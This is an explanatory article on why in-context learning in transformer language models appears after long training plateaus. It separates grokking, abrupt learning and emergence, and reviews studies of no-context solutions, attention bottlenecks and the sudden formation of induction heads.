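# Delayed generalisation and plateaus in in-context learning of language models

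## What are in-context learning, training plateaus and grokking?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples or patterns in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A model lacks this ability when training begins. In many experiments, performance barely changes for thousands of training steps, a stretch called a plateau, and then quickly climbs most of the way to its final level. Similar curves appear elsewhere in machine learning under the names "grokking" and "emergence". The three are easy to confuse, but they plot different things.

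### Training, loss and attention

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that actually follows, the loss is $-\log p$, which is near zero when $p$ is close to 1 and grows as $p$ shrinks. Each training step computes how the average loss over a batch of sequences would change with each weight (the gradient), then adjusts the weights slightly to lower that loss. When the answers are numbers, researchers usually use the squared error as the loss.

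Nearly all the models in this field are transformers, in which information moves between tokens through attention heads. A head working at position $i$ scores each token $j$ up to that point, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and brings a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to position $i$:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_j^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, x_i\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

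Here $x_i$ is the model's vector at position $i$, the four matrices $W$ are learned weights, and the numbers $a_{ij}$ form the head's attention pattern. One pair of heads has drawn particular interest since *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked it to in-context learning. The first, a previous-token head, passes each token information about the token just before it. The second, an induction head, uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

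### In-context learning and its two measures

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made in-context learning widely known with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. In its few-shot tests, the prompt typically contained 10 to 100 worked examples, followed by a new case for the model to complete. Each worked example in the prompt is called an in-context example, or shot.

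Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, turned this into a controlled experiment. Their prompts have the form

$$x_1,\ f(x_1),\ x_2,\ f(x_2),\ \dots,\ x_k,\ f(x_k),\ x_{\text{query}}$$

and the model has to output $f(x_{\text{query}})$. Suppose $f$ multiplies by a hidden number. A prompt with the pairs (1, 3), (2, 6) and (4, 12) and the query 5 calls for 15; if the pairs are (1, 7), (2, 14) and (4, 28), the same query calls for 35. No fixed answer to "5" is any use, so the model has to get the multiplier from the prompt. Garg and colleagues used a harder version, $f(x) = w^\top x$, in which $x$ and the hidden $w$ are lists of 20 random numbers and every training prompt gets a new $w$.

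After 500,000 training steps, their transformer had an error of 0.02 with 20 examples in the prompt and 0.0006 with 40. Always answering 0 would give an error of about 1. The model could not have reached errors this low by memorising the training tasks, because even the best-fitting of the 32 million different lists $w$ it was trained on would have left an error of around 0.2.

In-context learning can be measured by error or accuracy on the query. For ordinary text, which has no marked query, Olsson and colleagues used the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many documents. Later tokens have more context, so a model that uses context well has a clearly negative score. The researchers chose the 50th token as the baseline because the language and type of document are usually clear by then. The score is independent of any choice of task, but it does not show which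 behaviour has improved. A model could improve its score by getting better at repeating names from earlier in a document, without getting better at translating from examples.

### Grokking

The term "grokking" comes from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022). They trained small transformers to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network trained on half of the table's 9,312 entries. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 49 comes after 48.

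Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table, which the researchers had held out of training, the model showed very little sign of generalisation until step 100,000, and accuracy approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall again. Grokking is generalisation to held-out cases that comes long after the model has fitted its training data.

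Power and colleagues made that run an extreme case to show how late generalisation can come. They left out weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero and helps generalisation on these tasks. The delay also depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a table of permutations, with about 25–30% of the entries used for training, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. With much more data, the delay shrinks and the training and held-out curves run close together.

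A network can change internally while its test loss stays flat. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. It represents the numbers as rotations around a circle, at five frequencies, and composes the rotations. The researchers could therefore test the network during training by deleting those five frequencies from its output and measuring how much worse it did on the training data. If the network has memorised the answers, the deletion should do little harm. The network memorised until about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). From then until epoch 9,400, the deletion did more and more harm, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss fell sharply after that, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution.

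It is less clear how far grokking depends on weight decay. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without it or some other form of regularisation. But Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports grokking in a two-layer network without attention, trained with plain gradient descent and no regularisation, and the famous run modulo 97 had no weight decay either. So weight decay seems to make grokking happen sooner, but doesn't seem to be a general requirement. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reports grokking outside arithmetic, on images of digits, film reviews and molecules, though in a slightly non-standard set-up and in a weaker form.

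### Three curves that look alike

Abrupt learning is a plateau in the training loss itself that ends in a sudden drop. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The loss hardly fell between steps 50 and 150 and then dropped quickly. Plateaus in in-context learning can be far longer. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on linear functions of 10 inputs. It took 35,600 steps on average to leave the plateau and another 5,500 to finish learning.

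During the plateau in abrupt learning, the model is not yet good at its own training task, which is the clearest difference from grokking. It may have found a no-context solution, the best prediction it can make without using the in-context examples to identify the particular task. For linear functions whose hidden coefficients average zero, this solution is to answer 0 every time. Theorists often describe such a solution as a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction.

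A stall within one prompt involves no training. Researchers take a trained model, add in-context examples one at a time, and plot its accuracy on the query against the number of examples. *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that starts to generalise only once the prompt contains enough examples. A slow start of this kind can be due mainly to the problem rather than the model. If $w$ contains 20 unknown numbers and the prompt has fewer than 20 examples, there is not enough information to determine the answer, and even the best possible statistical method would make errors.

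| Curve | Horizontal axis | What is stuck | Does memorisation come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt learning | Training steps | The training loss, and performance on new cases with it | No |
| Grokking | Training steps | Performance on held-out cases; the model already fits its training data | Yes |
| Stall within one prompt | In-context examples, with fixed weights | Accuracy on the query | Does not apply: no weight changes |

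Abrupt learning and grokking seem to be related. Nanda and colleagues found that a task that groks on a small dataset shows abrupt learning when there is enough data, with training and test loss falling sharply together some way into training. One reading is that the general solution takes a long time to form in both cases, but with a small dataset the model can memorise the examples first, so training loss falls before the general solution has formed.

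### Why fresh data rule out grokking, and finite task sets bring it back

Most small-scale studies of in-context learning use online training, in which every batch is freshly drawn, so the model has no fixed training set to fit early. Training and test loss therefore coincide, including during plateaus. For this reason, Gopalani and Hu treat grokking as a phenomenon of fixed datasets, as do Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. The term is sometimes used more loosely. Gromov, for instance, applies it to earlier work on online training. When a paper reports that an in-context learner "groks", it helps to check whether the model could have memorised its training data.

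They can be if the number of tasks is finite. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew $M$ hidden lists $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$ once, before training. They built every training prompt from one of these lists, with fresh inputs and noise, so tasks recur even though prompts do not. This makes it possible to hold out an out-of-distribution task, which is a task of the same family that training never included (here, a new $w$).

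The prediction with the lowest possible training loss in this set-up does not need to solve a regression at all. It keeps the $M$ lists in memory and averages them, giving each a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}\left(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\right)^2\right)$$

where the sum runs over the examples seen so far, $y_j$ is the output in example $j$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A list that fits the examples well counts for a lot, and one that fits badly counts for almost nothing. This still uses the prompt, but only to pick from a stored collection, so it leans on in-weights learning: storing answers or tasks in the model's weights, as opposed to working them out from the prompt. Models trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved much like this formula. They did as well as possible on the tasks from training and badly on new ones.

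In the strict sense, grokking means that a model first fits its $M$ training tasks and only much later solves new ones. A finite task set makes this possible, but a model may never get beyond the tasks it has stored. Further training can also make a model lose an in-context ability it already had, which is called transience. He and colleagues, who used modular arithmetic as the in-context task, saw this in a six-layer model with 256 training tasks, whose accuracy on new tasks rose and then fell.

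They held out some tasks and, separately, some inputs, and certain models solved new tasks only on inputs seen in training. A "test accuracy" curve is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers held out tasks or inputs.

### Task diversity and task mixing

Two different properties of the training data are called "diversity". Task diversity is the number of distinct tasks from one family that the model is trained on. In the experiment by Raventós and colleagues, it is $M$, the number of different linear functions, and raising it makes the stored-list solution harder to sustain.

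Task mixing is training on several families of task at once. Kim and colleagues combined linear regression with families such as parity, where the inputs are strings of +1s and −1s and the answer is the product of the entries at certain hidden positions. They divided a fixed total batch size among the families, so each family got fewer prompts per step than it would have had alone. They use the term "task diversity" in their title, but they varied the mixture of families. A finding about how many linear functions a model needs therefore doesn't show whether parity problems help it learn linear functions.

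### Emergence with model size

A fourth curve has model size or training compute on its horizontal axis, and each point is a separate model. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In their data, the scores of GPT-3 models on a test of short additions, subtractions and multiplications stay close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jump at the model with 13 billion weights.

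Some of these jumps may come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 objection by Schaeffer and colleagues that all-or-nothing measures such as exact match can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability 0.5, the whole answer is right about 3% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it is right 59% of the time. Scoring may also explain plateaus during training when a paper plots only accuracy. It is less likely to explain abrupt learning, where the loss itself plateaus.

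Scoring does not explain every case either. Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, during the training of models with 14 million to 410 million weights, and it still jumped. Across ten random starting points per size, larger models jumped earlier on average, and some of the smallest had not jumped when training ended. Plotting the finished models' performance against their size would show this as emergence, even though the models differ partly in when, or whether, they left the plateau. The tasks were simple, such as continuing a repeated sequence, so how much of the emergence in Wei and colleagues' much larger models has the same cause remains an open question.

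## What is a model doing while its in-context learning stands still?

In most of the plateaus that researchers have studied, the model has already learned something simpler than the task requires, even though its loss is flat. Its predictions stay close to that simpler answer until the plateau ends. For some tasks, a short calculation gives the simpler answer in advance.

### The best answer without the examples

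Suppose a model has to predict $f(x)$ but makes no use of the examples that show which function $f$ is. If squared error is the loss, its best answer is the average of $f(x)$ over all the functions that could have produced the prompt:

$$g^*(x) = \arg\min_a \, \mathbb{E}_f\left[(f(x) - a)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_f\left[f(x)\right]$$

The no-context solution ignores the examples and predicts the average answer across tasks. For linear functions $f(x) = w \cdot x$ whose hidden coefficients $w$ vary around a mean $\mu$, that average is $\mu \cdot x$. If $\mu = (1, 1)$ and the query is $(2, 3)$, the model answers 5 whatever examples come before the query. If $\mu = 0$, it always answers 0, so it looks as though it has learned nothing.

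To tell these two situations apart, Kim and colleagues trained models on functions with non-zero means. In one run, every coefficient of the linear functions had a mean of −0.5, so the no-context solution was −0.5 times the sum of the inputs. During the plateau, the model's outputs were very close to this solution. It had learned the average function from its training data, but not how to find the function behind a particular prompt. With 10 inputs and coefficients of variance 1, the no-context solution has an expected squared error of 10, so the loss can't fall below 10 until the model starts using the examples.

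That run also included quadratic functions, with a mean of +0.5, and the model gave each prompt the no-context answer for that prompt's function family. So it was already using the examples to tell linear functions from quadratic ones, but not to tell one linear function from another.

For tasks with two possible answers, the no-context solution is a majority vote over the possible functions. In the parity task with 10 entries, where the answer is the product of two of them, there are 45 possible pairs. If five entries are −1, 25 pairs contain one entry of each sign and give −1, while the other 20 give +1, so answering −1 is right 56% of the time. Averaged over all inputs, the majority answer is right about 55.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues saw an accuracy of around 55% on the plateau, compared with 50% for random guessing.

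### A plateau can already involve some in-context learning

In an earlier result, the model does use the prompt during the plateau, but crudely. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences where the next token's probabilities depend only on the current token. Every training sequence came from a new chain with two or three possible tokens, so the model had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence.

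There are two natural ways to do this. One is to count how often each token has appeared, and the other is to count what has followed the current token. After the sequence A B A B A B A, the single-token counts slightly favour A, which makes up four of the seven tokens. But B has followed A all three times, and the best estimate from pairs gives B a probability of

$$\frac{c_{AB} + 1}{N_A + k} = \frac{3 + 1}{3 + 2} = 0.8$$

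where $c_{AB}$ is the number of times B followed A, $N_A$ is the number of times anything followed A, and $k$ is the number of possible tokens.

Edelman and colleagues compared the model's predictions with those of each strategy throughout training, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. At first the model gave every token the same probability. The loss then dropped quickly to near the level of the single-token strategy and stayed there for a long time, with the model's predictions close to that strategy's. When the loss dropped again, the predictions moved away from the single-token strategy and towards the pair strategy. A one-layer model's loss never dropped a second time. When the next token depended on the previous two, a larger model went through four stages: equal probabilities, single tokens, pairs and triples.

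Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied how a two-layer transformer computes the single-token answer, using chains with 10 possible tokens. They cut the connections between the model's components one at a time, replacing the information each carried with its average, and measured how much the predictions changed. On the plateau, the first attention layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the sequence, which amounts to counting tokens. The feedforward layer after it turns the counts into a prediction. The model barely uses the current token, although the pair strategy depends on it.

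The single-token strategy may slow a model's progress toward the pair strategy rather than help it. Edelman and colleagues also trained models on chains whose single-token frequencies carry no useful information. These models learned the pair strategy much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. This is fairly good evidence that the single-token strategy delays the pair strategy here, though changing the chains could also have made the pair statistics easier to learn in some other way.

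### Repeated outputs and nearly parallel vectors

Gopalani and Hu looked for signs of a plateau that do not depend on the task. Their main task is the moving-window sum, with 16 input numbers and sums modulo 17. The first output copies the first input, and each later output adds two neighbouring inputs, so an input that starts 5, 9, 14 gives 5, 14, 6. The rule never changes, so this isn't in-context learning in the strict sense, but the model must still fetch the right numbers from the prompt.

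The experiment used a transformer with one layer and one attention head. It left out the softmax because earlier work had attributed plateaus to softmax making gradients vanish. The plateau still appeared without softmax, and was longer with it. It also appeared in models with up to six layers and with a different optimiser.

During the plateau, the model gets the first output right and most of the others wrong. Gopalani and Hu call this a partial solution and found similar ones in other tasks. When adding numbers of up to four digits, the model first learns the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. When the prompt specifies how to reorder a list, the model first outputs the right items in the wrong order.

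The model's wrong outputs also often repeat the same token. In the moving-window sum, the share of outputs that equal the next output is small before training and reaches about 0.8 within roughly 50 steps. Over the same period, the model's internal vectors at different output positions become almost parallel. Excluding the first position, their average cosine similarity reaches about 0.95, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Because the model computes its outputs from these vectors, the repetition is not surprising. The vectors still point in clearly different directions just before the attention layer and become parallel within it.

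Gopalani and Hu tested whether the model picks up repetition from its training data by using running totals, where two consecutive outputs are never equal. The model no longer repeated tokens back to back, but it still used only a few different tokens in each output, and the similarity still rose to 0.8. On a task whose correct output is the first input repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Transformers therefore seem to learn repetition very easily, whether or not it is correct.

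Large language models go through a similar phase very early in training. Gopalani and Hu gave 100 school-level science questions to early checkpoints (saved copies from training) of four Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights. The average similarity between the vectors for the generated tokens was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many of the answers were a single token repeated, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 at step 600. The phase may have little to do with the later appearance of in-context learning, since in OLMo-2 it was largely over after a few hundred steps.

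### Supplying the finished attention pattern

After training on the moving-window sum, each output position attends to the one or two inputs it needs. Gopalani and Hu measured how close the model was to this pattern by the share of all attention that falls on the right inputs:

$$\text{attention progress} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j \in C(i)} |a_{ij}|}{\sum_i \sum_j |a_{ij}|}$$

Here $C(i)$ is the set of inputs that position $i$ needs, and the $a_{ij}$ are the attention weights. The measure uses absolute values because the weights can be negative without a softmax. It rises from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, with a noticeable part of the rise between steps 50 and 150, while the loss is barely falling.

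This correlation doesn't show whether slow attention causes the plateau, so the researchers tested for causation by intervening on the model. In one set of experiments, they multiplied the correct attention weights by a constant during training. In another, they froze some of the weights from a fully trained model and trained the rest from scratch.

| Intervention | Plateau | Similarity of vectors |
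|---|---|---|
| Correct attention weights × 10 from the start | Shorter | Peaks briefly at about 0.6 |
| Correct attention weights × 0.5 or × 0.2 from the start | Longer | Stays high for longer |
| Final embeddings and the attention weights that set the pattern | No significant plateau | Peaks at about 0.45 |
| Final embeddings and all attention weights | No significant plateau | Peaks at about 0.15 |
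| Final feedforward layer | Remains | Still collapses |
| Final embeddings and output layer | Remains | Still collapses |

The attention experiments had to include the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, because the same attention weights produce a different pattern if the embeddings change. The last row makes it unlikely that the embeddings themselves remove the plateau. The right attention pattern does, and once the model has it, the remaining layers learn their part quickly. A finished feedforward layer helps little while the model's attention is still retrieving the wrong numbers.

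Baherwani and colleagues found the same on two new tasks, one of which does require in-context learning. In that task, the model sees rows of coloured cells, and a lookup table determines each cell from three neighbouring cells in the row above. The model has to work out from earlier rows which of 256 tables the sequence uses. The plateau got longer as the rows got longer, and with 512 cells per row the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the three relevant cells, models left the plateau after about 100 steps, regardless of row length. The bonus contains no information about which table applies, so the main obstacle seems to have been finding the right cells rather than working out the rule. Patching fully formed attention patterns into earlier Pythia checkpoints also brings out abilities they don't otherwise show.

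### Why attention is slow to start

These interventions supply an attention pattern that the model would otherwise have to find, but they don't explain why finding it takes so long. Gopalani and Hu leave that question open. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) partly attribute the delay to attention being unable to learn until the output layer has learned something.

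Their main task is to decide whether a string contains one particular symbol, which the model has to discover from labelled strings. In a model with one attention head, the output is

$$f = \sum_i \beta_i \gamma_i - 1$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the share of attention on symbol $i$ and $\beta_i$ is the output weight for that symbol. The shares add up to 1. If all the output weights have the same value $b$, then $f = b - 1$ wherever the attention goes. Moving attention has no effect on the loss, so the gradient for attention is zero. Only when the output weight of the right symbol starts to stand out does it pay to attend to that symbol.

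In ordinary training with 50 symbols, the output weights separated first, and attention began to change only at about step 31. Training only the output weights gave an accuracy of 0.86, while training only attention gave 0.50, which is chance. Taking one attention step and then training the output weights gave 0.76. Adding one output step before the attention step raised this to 1.00.

The order also mattered in a small in-context task where the model had to continue pairs of tokens seen earlier in the prompt. Accuracy was 0.26 with the attention step first and 1.00 with the output step first. (The researchers had built in the previous-token head, so the model only had to learn the matching.)

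This result is compatible with the claim that attention is the bottleneck. Gopalani and Hu found that a model whose attention is already trained learns the rest quickly, but attention can't finish training until the model has learned part of the rest. So during part of the plateau, the output layer may be learning while attention can't yet learn. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that this may help explain abrupt learning. The order seems to matter less in wider models. In a task with four heads, training attention alone reached 0.94, possibly because some heads happened to start with useful output weights.

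### Is there hidden progress in every plateau?

Gopalani and Hu's attention measure rises before the loss falls, and so does the measure that Nanda and colleagues used for modular addition. Both measures require knowing the solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, notes that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. They can therefore choose a measure knowing how training ended, and a measure that stayed flat until the end would probably attract less attention. These two examples therefore don't show that every plateau conceals steady progress.

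*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which the usual measures show almost nothing during the plateau. Its main task, on which networks grok, is to say whether two whole numbers have the same parity. In four runs, Lin and Wang isolated the part of the network's output that follows the correct rule, much as Nanda and colleagues had done. This part began to help on held-out cases only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss began to fall. A measure of how strongly the rule appeared in one hidden layer also stayed near zero until the end of the plateau.

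Lin and Wang did find a change during the plateau, using a different kind of test. At many points on the plateau, they raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored it and recorded when the network generalised. Early in the plateau, the size of the adjustment had no consistent relation to when the network generalised. Later, larger increases reliably led to earlier generalisation, and larger decreases to later generalisation. This pattern was present about 4,000 epochs before the undisturbed network reached 90% accuracy on held-out cases, while its accuracy was still at chance.

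So a flat progress measure is weak evidence that nothing is happening. It is less clear that Lin and Wang found progress in the same sense as Gopalani and Hu. An orderly response to weight decay suggests that the network's path to the solution is already set, but the network may not have formed any part of the solution yet. Lin and Wang also selected runs with long, clean plateaus for this task (105 of 1,000 runs qualified, and they analysed 30), so the result may not hold for other runs.

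The choice of measure could also explain why two of the attention studies differ. Baherwani and colleagues tracked how widely each head spread its attention in one task, where each output depends on three of 16 input bits. The spread changed sharply, at the same moment as the loss. A head that has only begun to favour the right tokens still spreads its attention widely, so their measure could easily miss the gradual shift that Gopalani and Hu saw. It's also possible that attention does change more suddenly in the harder task.

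The best evidence for steady hidden progress in an in-context task comes from the Markov chains, because there the progress follows from a theory of the training process. Gibson and colleagues simplified the transformer to very few parameters, two of which matter most for leaving the single-token plateau. One makes the first layer attend to the previous token, and the other makes the second layer look for earlier occurrences of the current token. Both start near zero and grow steadily during the plateau. The loss hardly changes until they are large enough for attention to become selective, and then it drops sharply.

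Weak regularities in the data push both parameters in the right direction, so the model does not have to wait for a chance fluctuation. For example, the token from two steps back is slightly more likely than average to come up again. The theory predicts that without this regularity, the previous-token parameter will at first grow with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The researchers removed the regularity by randomly redrawing the second-to-last token of each sequence, and the parameter grew as predicted. Their predictions about timing also held in some standard transformers, but more sophisticated optimisers and ways of encoding position introduced effects the theory doesn't capture.

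## Why does the circuit for copying from context appear so suddenly?

The two parameters that Gibson and colleagues watched grow during the Markov-chain plateau belong to the induction circuit. This circuit consists of a previous-token head and an induction head, and it usually appears within a short stretch of training. The leading explanation is that each part of the circuit helps very little without the others, so training barely improves any one part until the others have started to work.

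### How two heads copy

Suppose a prompt contains the tokens A B, then some other text, then A again. If the pattern repeats, B comes next. A transformer can work this out in two steps, which take place in different layers:

1. In the earlier layer, the previous-token head at B attends to the token just before it and adds information about A to B's vector. That vector now records both that the token is B and that A preceded it. The head does the same at every other position.
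2. In the later layer, the induction head at the second A looks for a token whose vector records A as its predecessor. It finds B, attends to it and copies its identity to the current position, which makes B more likely as the next token.

B's record of the token before it determines where the induction head attends, and B's identity determines what the head copies. The rule therefore works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

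A single layer can't do this, because an attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions involved. Before the first step, B's vector contains nothing about A. A head could find the earlier A, but not the token after it. (There is more than one way round this. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a circuit that looks up the position of the earlier A and then moves one place forward.)

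Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reduced the circuit to two numbers, which make it easy to see how much the halves depend on each other. One number, $\beta$, sets how strongly each token attends to the token before it. The other, $\alpha$, sets how strongly the later head attends to a match. If the prompt has $N$ pairs of an item and its label, followed by a query item, the share of the query's attention that falls on the correct label is roughly

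$$\text{share} = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y} + 2N}, \qquad y = \alpha \cdot \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + N}$$

With eight pairs, this gives:

| | No matching ($\alpha = 0$) | Strong matching ($\alpha = 5$) |
|---|---|---|
| No preference for the previous token ($\beta = 0$) | 6% | 10% |
| Strong preference for the previous token ($\beta = 5$) | 6% | 88% |

The previous-token head achieves nothing by itself, and matching by itself achieves very little.

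### The jump in language models

In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported examining 34 transformers, with up to 13 billion weights, at many points during training. In models with at least two layers, in-context learning improved abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Before this window, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats below the loss on the 50th (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats, so the model typically gave the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the 50th. The gap then stayed about the same for the rest of training and was similar in small and large models.

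Induction heads formed in the same window. The researchers identified them by giving the model a repeated random sequence of tokens and checking whether, on the second pass, a head attended to the token that had come next the first time and made it more likely. The training loss also had a visible bump, which is striking because the loss averages over many kinds of prediction. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

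The changes on individual tokens point to copying in particular. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at finishing the repeated name "The Dursleys". They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. A general improvement in reading wouldn't cause that mistake.

All of this is still correlation, so the researchers also intervened in two ways. The first was to build the previous-token head's job into the architecture. The key of a token is the vector $k_j = W_K x_j$ that other positions match against when they decide whether to attend to it. The altered models used

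$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1 - s)\,k_{j-1}$$

where $s$ is a learned number between 0 and 1, so each key could include the previous token. One-layer models now showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier. This supports the idea that models normally have to wait for the two heads to fit together.

The second intervention was to remove heads from trained models. In small models without feedforward layers, nearly all of the in-context learning disappeared with the induction heads. The researchers didn't run this test on their largest models, and they had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each. They graded their own evidence accordingly:

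| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Induction heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with feedforward layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Other circuits that combine heads from different layers might form in the same window, and the correlations in large models can't separate their contribution from that of induction heads. Removing heads also gives limited evidence. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the top induction head from small open models and measured their ability to complete copied sequences. In the smallest Pythia model, removing the feedforward layer at the same depth did more damage than removing the head (2.16 against 1.41 on the paper's measure). So a large effect shows that a head contributes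 to copying, but not that it is the main contributor.

### Why training has little to work with at first

Reddy looked for the cause of the jump in a much smaller network, with two attention layers of one head each and a classifier on top. Each prompt had eight labelled items, followed by a query item from the same class as at least one of them. There were 32 possible labels. Reddy tested the network on new classes with randomly assigned labels to check that it was using the prompt.

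Accuracy rose slowly, then jumped to nearly 100%. Reddy tracked four measures during training. The query's attention to labels in general and the probability that the network answered with a label from the prompt both rose in the slow phase. Picking at random from the eight labels in the prompt is right 12.5% of the time, compared with 3% for picking from all 32. The two measures of the induction circuit, attention to the previous token and attention to the correct label, rose only at the jump.

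To test whether the slow phase helped cause the jump, Reddy ran the task with only eight labels, so every label appeared in every prompt and picking one at random gained nothing. Four of six runs then failed to learn the task and drifted to a worse solution. Stopping the query from favouring labels over items made little difference in a simplified version of the network. The jump seems to depend on the classifier learning to turn a label's vector into an answer.

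Reddy's equation for the loss shows why that might be. With $L$ possible labels and $N$ pairs in the prompt, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\right), \quad z = \frac{e^y - 1}{e^y + 2N}\,\xi, \quad z' = \frac{e^y}{e^y + 2N}\,\xi$$

Here $y$ is the same quantity as before, and $\xi$ measures how well the classifier reads labels. All three parameters start at zero. While $\xi$ is zero, $z$ and $z'$ are zero wherever the query attends, so neither attention parameter has a gradient. The classifier does have one, of size

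$$\frac{L - N}{L(2N+1)}$$

which is about 0.04 for 32 labels and eight pairs, and exactly zero for eight labels. Once $\xi$ has grown a little, there is a gradient for $\alpha$, and once $\alpha$ has grown, there is one for $\beta$. Each parameter sits inside an exponential that feeds into the next, so the gains compound and the loss falls off what Reddy calls a cliff. The order agrees with Han and Ghoshdastidar's finding that the output layer has to start learning before attention can.

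*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer's training with 19 parameters. Three of them grow much larger than the rest and together form an induction head. Training only these three gave very similar results, with the head appearing slightly earlier. At least in this set-up, the other parameters aren't needed to explain the jump, which eases the concern that an equation with three hand-picked parameters leaves out something important.

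### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by intervening on a real network while it trained. They used a method they call clamping, which fixes some of the network's internal activity to what a finished circuit would produce and lets the rest learn.

Each prompt had two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a query showing one of the two characters. There were 50 characters and five labels, and the labels changed at random between prompts so that the network couldn't memorise them. Accuracy first stayed at about 50%, because the network had learned to answer with one of the two labels in the prompt but not to pick the right one. It then jumped to 99.99%, and the network also did well on characters it had never seen.

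For the clamping tests, Singh and colleagues kept only one head in the second layer:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Where the previous-token head attends | What that head writes; matching; copying | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
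| Copying | The previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| The previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

The plateau largely disappears when only one part of the circuit is left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that the circuit has three interacting parts: the previous-token head, matching and copying. They compare learning these parts to learning three quantities whose product must reach a target value. In the simplest version, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$, and the rate at which $a$ improves is $(1 - abc)\,bc$. If all three start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. If $a$ starts at 0.1 but $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the rate is 0.9, about 90 times as fast.

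Gopalani and Hu removed a plateau by supplying a finished attention pattern, which may make the second row surprising. Their model had one attention layer, so the pattern solved the whole problem of fetching the right numbers. Here, the previous-token head's pattern is only the first step, and the network still has to learn how to use the information.

Whether matching or copying sets the timing of the jump depends on the data. More characters slowed only the learning of matching, while more labels slowed only the learning of copying. Both delayed the jump. The importance of copying was a new finding, as most earlier work had treated it as the easy part. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports a similar dependence in a recall task, where the plateau gets longer with more pairs in the prompt and with a larger vocabulary.

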